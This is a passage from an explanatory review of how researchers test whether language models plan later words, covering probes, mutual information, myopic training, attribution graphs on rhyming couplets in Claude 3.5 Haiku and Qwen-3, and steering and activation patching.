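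The probe then has to predict tokens in texts it has not seen. *Where's the Plan?* used 1,000 texts for training and kept 200 for testing. The largest Gemma model in that study has 5,376 numbers in each hidden state and 262,208 tokens in its vocabulary, so $W$ has about 1.4 billion entries. A probe of that size could probably fit 1,000 examples even if their labels were random, so high accuracy on the training texts is very weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about later tokens.

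A probe's accuracy on new texts also needs to be compared with a baseline, because some tokens are easy to guess without the hidden state. *Internal Planning in Language Models* gives the extreme case of a target that never changes, which a probe would predict perfectly even though the hidden state contains no information about it. *Where's the Plan?* therefore compares its probes with a unigram baseline, which uses only token frequencies.

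A more powerful probe isn't necessarily better. If a model always writes its most likely token, the text so far determines everything that follows. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct that text from the hidden states and repeat the model's computation to predict later words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that such a probe can learn any task if the representation preserves its input and there is enough training data. A probe therefore measures how easily a probe of its kind can extract the information.

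### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in", where the model predicts "New", also reveals "York".

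One linear method predicted the later token directly. A second linear method predicted GPT-J's final hidden state at the later position, which the model's own output layer then converted into a token.

They also transplanted hidden states into another context. They gave GPT-J an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and at one layer replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from "in". If GPT-J then produced "New York City", the transplanted state must have contained enough information to produce it. In a second version, they replaced the ordinary prompt with ten artificial tokens and trained these to make GPT-J produce the later tokens, without changing GPT-J.

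The approximate results below are for the token after the next one ("York" in the example). They combine Pal and colleagues' separate figures for short and long context tokens at layer 14, where the learned prompt worked best.

| Method | Correct first guess |
|---|---|
| Linear, predicting the token | 25% |
| Linear, predicting a later hidden state | 25% |
| Transplant into an ordinary prompt | 20% |
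| Transplant into a learned prompt | 49% |

The paper reports a best accuracy of over 48%, achieved with the learned prompt. This is more than double the 20.1% accuracy of a bigram baseline, which guesses a token from the one before it. The linear methods at this layer beat the baseline by only about five percentage points.

The gap between 25% and 49% has two likely causes. First, during a transplant, GPT-J also receives the tokens it originally generated in between, so its input includes "New" when it predicts "York", whereas a linear probe receives only the earlier hidden state. Second, GPT-J's remaining layers process the transplanted state further and can use everything the model learned in training about stadiums and cities. The result shows that one hidden state can contain enough information for GPT-J to compute a later token, but not that GPT-J had already computed it.

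The test texts also made later tokens easier to predict. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the learned prompt's accuracy rose from 26% when GPT-J's confidence in that prediction was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Multi-token names don't explain the overall result, because accuracy for them was about the same or slightly lower (44%). But the later token is easiest to read where the text is most predictable, which is where a model has the least need to plan.

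Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the next token, but the learned prompt did best in the middle layers for tokens further ahead. A researcher who probed only the last layer could therefore miss much of the information a model has about later words.

### From ordinary text to a rhyming couplet

*Where's the Plan?* used linear probes to compare ordinary text with text that has a known constraint on a later word. In ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, the probes became less accurate as the target token got farther away. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of the three models tested. The probes were simple and trained on 1,000 texts, so the hidden states may still have contained a small amount of information about the eighth token.

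For the couplets, each model read a first line and wrote the second. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The rhyme word came, on average, eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes for ordinary text predicted the token eight tokens ahead.

Comparing positions is more informative. In ordinary text, a token becomes easier to predict as it gets closer. In the couplets, however, probes on the largest models predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. This drop would be hard to explain if the line break held only the usual amount of information about later text.

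In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break over the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear advantage, but the confidence intervals for the smaller ones included zero. Each figure comes from the layer with the largest gap, which exaggerates small gaps. With 200 test couplets, chance can easily produce a five-point difference in one layer, and the researchers had many layers to choose from. This selection could explain part of the 11-point gap but is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap.

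The model may still have access to the rhyme despite the drop after the line break, because attention can reach the hidden state at the line break from every later position. The model doesn't need to copy the rhyme into each of those positions, so a probe that reads only the current position can underestimate how much of the line the model has prepared.

The peak at the line break also does not prove that the model has chosen "night". The paper points out that the line break may simply attend to "fright" and take in information about it. A probe could learn from other couplets that "night" often follows "fright", just as a brain decoder could guess a noun from the verb before it. Probes at "fright" worked best in the early layers, which fits the idea that the word alone is enough to make a good guess at its rhyme. As with brain recordings, a useful baseline would predict the later word from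 the earlier one alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the original couplets, and patterns in its writing may also have made some endings easier for the probes to guess, even though the researchers asked for varied topics and rhymes. But the rhyme score may understate how often the probes were right, because the pronouncing dictionary the researchers used to check rhymes doesn't contain every valid pair.

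### Measuring shared information without a probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe on later tokens. It compresses a set of hidden states into one of a small number of codes, using a neural network that learns only to reconstruct those states from the code. One code summarises everything the model computed before its output, except in the last layer. Another summarises the last-layer hidden state from which the model chooses a later token. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

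$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are only two early codes and two later codes, all equally common. If the early code always determines the later one, they share 1 bit of information. If they match 90% of the time, they share about 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated, they share none.

The researchers trained their own small models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. Some learned to continue strings from an artificial grammar. In these models, the early computation shared the most information with the choice of the next token, and the shared information fell to about a fifth of that amount by ten tokens later. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline.

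Other models read a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. When the path had two intermediate points, the early computation shared more information with the second than with the first, so the shared information did not decline steadily. The paper compares this to how a person might work backwards from the goal.

The design of the task allows a simpler explanation, which the paper partly suggests. In the short version, the goal connects to only two points, one on each of two correct paths. The start connects to at least four, because two false trails also begin there. The point just before the goal is easier to find in the list, so a model could have information about it early without having worked out a whole path.

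Because there were two correct paths, the experiment could also test for information about an answer the model did not give. In the short task, the early computation of a model with ordinary training shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a false trail. In the long task, the ratio was only 1.45. All of these paths appear in the prompt, so the mention of a point there can't by itself explain the difference. But only the correct paths lead to the goal, so some of the difference may again come from the point next to the goal.

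These values can be compared only within one experiment, because the researchers divide each value by the largest in the same analysis. A fifth of the maximum for the grammar therefore isn't comparable with a fifth of the maximum for the paths. The compression is also drastic, reducing an average of 591,360 numbers in the short path task to one of 256 codes, which can carry at most 8 bits. Low mutual information may therefore mean that the code lost the relevant detail.

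The same paper trained two-layer probes on the grammar. Their accuracy was clearly above chance only for the next token and changed little for tokens further ahead, whereas the mutual information fell gradually with distance. Neither method separates preparation from regularities in the text. If early tokens restrict what can follow under the grammar, the early and later hidden states will share information even if the model does not prepare for later tokens.

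The contrast between the grammar and the paths still makes it unlikely that language models have one fixed planning scope. People's planning scope also varies with the task and the time available, but these models had the same architecture and the same amount of computation per token.

### Looking ahead in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe can test whether their hidden states already contain the answer at the start. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small nonlinear probes on hidden states from such reasoning in 12 tasks. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In a model the researchers had trained on these tasks, the probe assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and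 0.97 after the last. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could have accounted for the last digit before counting it, but the probe's results showed no sign that it had.

On general knowledge questions, probes often did better than chance from the first few tokens of the reasoning. They were still less accurate than the model's own answers without written reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression rather than a plan. When they probed for upcoming tokens in the reasoning, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens but not for later ones, except in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern.

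For the digit task, probes predicted the length of the reasoning well from hidden states at the start. The model counts the digits one by one, so a longer sequence leads to longer reasoning, and a probe can predict the length of the reasoning from the length of the input alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had planned the whole procedure. Predictions were poor in a task where the length of the reasoning depended on a path through a graph instead.

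### What a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word a random label, so "dog" might get label 12 wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. They define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

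| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn random labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used the intended property or something else.

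Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. Planning studies that compare layers or positions have the same problem. A probe may score higher at "fright" than at the line break only because the word itself is easier to recognise there.

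A control task for couplets could assign each first-line rhyme word a random partner, so that "fright" always goes with "table". If a probe learned these partners from some couplets and predicted them correctly in others, it might also have predicted real rhymes by memorizing word pairs. *Where's the Plan?* instead used word frequencies and comparisons between positions.

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses the language model itself with a trained prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was more selective than competing probes. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. If the hidden states clearly identify each word, a probe can easily look up that word's random label.

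A probe for planning may be more likely to exploit position than word identity. Someone who knows that a token is near the end of a line can often guess that punctuation is coming. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from written reasoning will work. Whether a transplant works depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. The real probes did better than those trained on shuffled labels in every case, which means they had picked up more than position.

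### Prepared for later or left over

Even if a probe has memorised nothing, the model may have computed the information it reads for the current token rather than the later one. At "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model needs information about the city to write "New". The same information helps it write "York" one token later, with no extra computation. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Under the alternative, pre-caching, the model computes something that is useful only later.

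The paper separates the two by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error on a later token also changes how the model processes earlier positions, because the later position uses their hidden states. The paper's "myopic training" blocks that influence. The model can still look back at earlier hidden states, but training no longer favours computing something at one position because it will help at a later one. If myopic models do much worse than ordinary models, the ordinary models were probably pre-caching.

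An artificial task showed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. At each step, the model received a random number $x_n$. It usually had to repeat that number, but sometimes had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. Calculating all ten sines at once is hard for a small model, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the hidden state at step $n$, although the model didn't need it for the current output. The probes couldn't have calculated it from $x_n$ themselves, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

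When the sum was required on 10% of steps, the ordinary model had an error of 0.016. The myopic model had an error of 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model still did far better than the myopic model when the sum was required on only 1% of steps, even though a given sine then had about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of never being needed.

For ordinary language, myopic training made much less difference. Three versions of GPT-2 that the researchers trained from scratch had these losses (lower is better):

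| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions improved the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that improvement, or about 94%, although its training never encouraged it to prepare information at one position for use at another. Most of GPT-2's gain from earlier hidden states can therefore come from information that was useful when the model first computed it and remained available afterward. Pre-caching, or preparing information for later positions, mattered more in the larger Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

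An average over all tokens could hide occasional planning. If preparing a rhyme reduced the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, the average would change by only 0.01. The experiment also compares ways of training whole models, so it can't show whether a particular hidden state, such as the one at a line break, contains something prepared for later.

### Readable but unused

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes could read the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest model of each family, but replacing that state substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

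A probe can also miss a later word that the model has already stored. The model might store the word in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread it over several positions when the probe reads only one. A failed probe therefore doesn't rule out planning, just as a speaker may have thought of the second noun even when a distractor has no effect.

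## Attribution graphs: tracing a written word back to an earlier plan

An attribution graph starts from a word the model has just chosen and traces what contributed to it, whereas a probe predicts a later word from a hidden state. If a representation of "rabbit" that was active several words earlier contributed to the choice, researchers have found a possible plan, which they can test by changing that representation. Unlike training a probe, this method doesn't require them to decide in advance which word or property to look for.

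### How to build the graph

Researchers could trace contributions from neuron to neuron, but the result would be hard to read, because a neuron in a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this problem. A transcoder is a separate network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to imitate its output. For an input $h$, it calculates

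$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the activations of the transcoder's units, called features, and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The function $f$ sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both errors in $\hat{y}$ and activity in $z$, so the transcoder learns to use only a few features for each token. This makes each feature more likely to represent a single concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line.

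*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

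To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term to the replacement at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They also keep the scaling factors that normalise the original model's hidden states, and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the error terms would produce it with any transcoder, however poor.

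With these parts fixed, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a "rabbit" feature at the line break has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature promoting the token "rabbit" at the end of the line has a strength of 0.5. The earlier feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, so if the later feature's total input is 5, the earlier one supplies 40% of it.

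The researchers start from one output token and repeat this calculation back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph, keeping the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%.

Researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. They also group features that play the same role, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

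### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line to make "rabbit" the most likely word.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, seven words earlier. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, fed into features for words with a similar ending. Those features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The features for both words then contributed to features at the end of the second line that promoted the token "rabbit".

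The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the features for the candidate words and the rhyme, and by adding features for other words and rhymes. Making these changes at the line break strongly affected the probability of the last word. They then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This intervention affected the last word only at the line break, the one position where the "rabbit" and "habit" features had been active.

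If adding "green" simply made the model more likely to write about green things, it should also have had some effect at other positions. The model apparently uses information from the line break when it writes the ending.

Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like", to find out whether the planned ending also shaped the words before it. The same "rabbit" features contributed to features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different transition there, one that suited "habit". This is backward planning, because a representation of the last word influenced a word three places before it.

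They also let the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred. The model changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending. In another test, they added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 lines if they tried both words in every poem.

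One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". Adding the "green" feature changed the second line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and adding "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead sensibly to their new endings, but neither rhymes with "light". The added feature was strong enough to override the rhyme, so the 70% shows how much control a representation at the line break can have, but not that the model had already planned "night" there. Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot couplet is better evidence of what the model does by itself, because it weakens a representation that was already present.

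In another published example, the researchers added the "rabbit" feature and the model's output ended in "a timid hare". The feature therefore seems to represent the idea of the animal as well as the word, which matters for the claim that the model has planned a word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, so we don't know how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans words ahead when it writes a couplet.

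### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They tested five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. The largest model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% if a matching vowel also counted. The researchers then made graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model, using transcoders that each covered one layer.

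In the larger models, most of the graphs showed a different process from the one in the rabbit couplet. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Partway through, features that normally occur two to four tokens before the end of a line became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features marked the line ending. This attention brought information about the sound "-ayed" into the second line, which eventually led the model to write "laid".

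Hanna and Ameisen tested each part of this circuit on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. When they suppressed the line-ending features at the end of the first line, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time. Suppressing the features that signal an approaching line end had a similar effect. Strengthening them early in the second line made the same models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

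If the models plan, they most likely do so in the rhyme features at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when a matching vowel was counted as a rhyme. This is a substantial effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model produced full rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention. The researchers count it as forward planning.

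However, it is a weaker kind than in the rabbit couplet, because the features represent a sound rather than a particular word, and the model has just read a word with that sound. A feature for "-ayed" at "stayed" may simply encode how "stayed" ends. The model later uses this feature to choose a rhyme, but it need not have represented "laid" in advance.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen asked whether steering also produced a line that suited the new rhyme. Steering changed the earlier words, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did, but a changed line doesn't necessarily lead up to the new rhyme any better. The researchers therefore removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each of them. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often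 after it, but it was about equally likely to do so after either line.

They repeated the test without steering. The models used the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the altered line and close to 100% of the time after the original line. This comparison is not very informative, because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model had already completed the original line with the original rhyme. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

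The test might miss some planning, though. Many words rhyme with "stayed", and they need very different lead-ups, so a line that prepares for one of them may not lead up to the others any better. Steering towards a sound is therefore a less sensitive test than steering towards a single word like "rabbit". The results for the two largest models did lean slightly towards backward planning.

A few graphs for Qwen-3 14B contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued simple children's stories, phrases like "had a recurring dream" sometimes appeared. Even for Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it suitably. This suggests planning over a short phrase at most. The same method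 did find backward planning in an easier task, choosing between "a" and "an".

We can't tell from these two studies whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans couplets and Qwen-3 mostly doesn't, because the researchers also used different transcoders and chose their examples differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that models learn it only after they run out of simpler ways to improve their predictions, which would make it more likely in larger models.

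### What the replacement leaves out

A transcoder can show a planned word only if it has learned a feature for that word. Adding more features doesn't entirely solve this, because features can become too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which they acknowledge is laborious and probably loses information.

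Rhymes seem to be particularly affected. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups report in a review that models predicting a rhyme for "bent" appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". They don't know whether the model combines these rough clues or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature. Hanna and Ameisen had to search for rhyme features with a rule that missed a fair number of them, so their steering may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

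Error terms leave another gap. They can contribute to later features, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so the trace stops there. For the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In one request with scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled tokens was error, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. They say that they found interesting mechanisms in other cases despite the errors, and that their graphs are only partial descriptions.

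Even a transcoder without any error could reach the right output in a different way from the original model. A cross-layer transcoder may replace a long chain of steps with one feature, which makes the graph easier to read but can hide steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs assigned to pairs of features with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But their predictions were reasonably good only for effects a few layers later, and much worse after many layers.

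Some interventions are also weaker tests than they look. With the technique that Lindsey and colleagues used, changes in features before a certain layer automatically agree with the graph. The researchers acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's output. The evidence from the rabbit couplet is good by that standard, because it is mainly the text the model wrote.

### Why the model looked back

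Keeping the attention patterns fixed makes the contributions easy to calculate, but it means the graph doesn't explain those patterns. A graph can show that information about "rabbit" moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the line break at that point.

Ameisen and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". They say this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless", and that they focused on cases where attention wasn't the main part of the explanation.

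Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs leave out the attention calculations, which are a main part of how Qwen-3 rhymes its couplets, since the model retrieves the rhyme by attending to the end of the first line. They therefore needed experiments outside the graph. They suppressed the features for an approaching line end and identified the five attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each form their own attention pattern) whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. Blocking this attention reduced rhyming, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features did, so the features probably also affected rhyming in ways that did not depend on these five heads. Other researchers have since proposed attribution graphs that include the attention calculations.

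### Human labels and chosen examples

The label "rabbit" is a person's interpretation of the texts that activate a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that people can misinterpret features even in arithmetic, where it is possible to check every case, and concepts in ordinary language are harder to check. From text examples alone, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. If adding the "rabbit" feature makes the model end a line with "rabbit", that is also evidence that the label is roughly right.

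Selection bias is harder to correct for. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They defend the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and one well-tested couplet is enough for that. Estimating how often models plan would require a set of prompts chosen beforehand and a way to count the failures. Hanna and Ameisen come closer to this with their 985 first lines, but they made graphs only for couplets that rhymed.

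Each graph also describes a single prompt. It can trace how the model reached "rabbit" after "grab it", but not the general procedure the model uses to write couplets, if it has one.

### Cost and replication

Training the transcoders takes most of the computing resources. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, storing the activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens of text would take more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing them all at once by working in smaller batches. Using trained transcoders takes far fewer resources. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two to make a graph for their 14-billion-parameter model, and could run all their experiments in about a day on one large graphics processor, though they recommend three terabytes of disk space. Ameisen and colleagues argue that training a transcoder is worth the effort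 because researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts, and that simpler transcoders or even ordinary neurons can still give useful results.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the rabbit experiments on it. Anthropic has published interactive graphs that readers can use to check how the researchers grouped and interpreted the features, but readers can't use them to check whether an intervention works. For open models, anyone with suitable transcoders can use *circuit-tracer* to build graphs and change features.

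Other groups have reproduced many of the general findings on small open models, such as the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2, where earlier work had already explained how the model chooses a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The transcoder produced sensible features, but the explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one. It also included a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

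The Qwen-3 study comes closest to repeating the rabbit couplet experiment on open models, but it did not find the same long-range backward planning. It also isn't fully independent, because Ameisen worked on both studies and Hanna did the research through an Anthropic fellowship. An independent team could repeat the Qwen-3 experiments, because the models, transcoders and code are public. But researchers will need transcoders for larger open models to find out whether the rabbit result holds more widely, and these are still scarce.

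## Interventions on hidden states: changing the plan and watching the text

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states directly. This doesn't require a transcoder, so it works on any open model. Steering adds a direction to a hidden state, and activation patching replaces the hidden state with one from a different prompt. If a change at the end of a couplet's first line alters the last word of the second, the hidden state at that position affects a word the model has yet to write. Showing that this hidden state contains a plan is harder, and studies of rhyming couplets have reached different conclusions about similar models.

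### Steering towards another rhyme

After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they take one set of first lines with each ending and average the hidden states in each set at the same layer and position. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by a constant $m$:

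$$v_{\ell,i} = m\left(\bar{h}^{\,\text{ight}}_{\ell,i} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{ing}}_{\ell,i}\right), \qquad h'_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell,i} + v_{\ell,i}$$

The model then continues from $h'$ instead of $h$. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single line and keeps what distinguishes the two sets. Maar and colleagues set $m$ to 1.5. If one of the numbers in the hidden state averages 2 for "-ing" and 6 for "-ight", steering adds 1.5 × 4 = 6, so its value for a typical "-ing" line rises from 2 to 8, overshooting the "-ight" average. They found that $m = 1$ often worked, but slightly larger values worked more consistently.

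The study tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The couplets covered ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme with one another). Each family had 85 first lines for calculating the averages and 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line.

In each prompt, the hidden state was changed at only one token, either the end of the first line's last word or the line break after it. Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the earlier layers. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly, although some of the weakest rhymers, such as the base Gemma3 1B, did so much less often. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

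Spelling doesn't seem to explain the effect. Rhyming words that a model splits into several tokens can share the last one, but between 51% and 72% of the rhyme words were single tokens, depending on the model family. The results also barely changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the test lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

### Completing the line without its rhyme

A new ending doesn't show that the model chose the earlier words to suit it. To test for this backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. For example, after a line about a house of "reddish brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, the model gets only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still tends to choose a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words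 of the second line must themselves make that rhyme more likely.

The researchers estimated how many rhymes would occur by chance from the frequency of words from the other nine families, and all 23 models exceeded that estimate. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though it is weaker in small models.

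The subject of the poem could explain part of this result. A first line that ends in "light" is often about stars or darkness, so the second line may be too, which makes "night" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. The comparison with other families doesn't remove this effect. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line keeps its subject while the second leads to a new rhyme. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "night", so it may change the subject as well as the rhyme.

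The test also gives little evidence of how far ahead the model plans, because only one word is missing. In the brick couplet, steering towards "-ain" changed the preferred ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is easy to predict. A model that chose its rhyme only two or three words before the end could therefore pass.

Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of backward planning in Qwen-3, but in their test the first line stayed in the prompt and the steering continued. They also steered strongly, multiplying the original rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7, values they had found by hand. Steering this strong may have made the model produce the new rhyme whether or not the line led up to it. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test is more sensitive to what the line itself contributes, including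 any contribution from its subject.

### Patching one couplet with another

For activation patching, *Where's the Plan?* used pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by the start of the second line, "and hoped that". The researchers ran the "fear" prompt and saved its hidden state at one layer and position. Then they ran the "fright" prompt, put the saved state in the same place, and let the model finish the line. After a patch at the last word in layer 1, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

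The other pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a patch changes the subject less than it would with unrelated words. For each layer and position, the models wrote 20 lines per pair, or 100 in all. Replacing the hidden state with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect depends on what the researchers insert.

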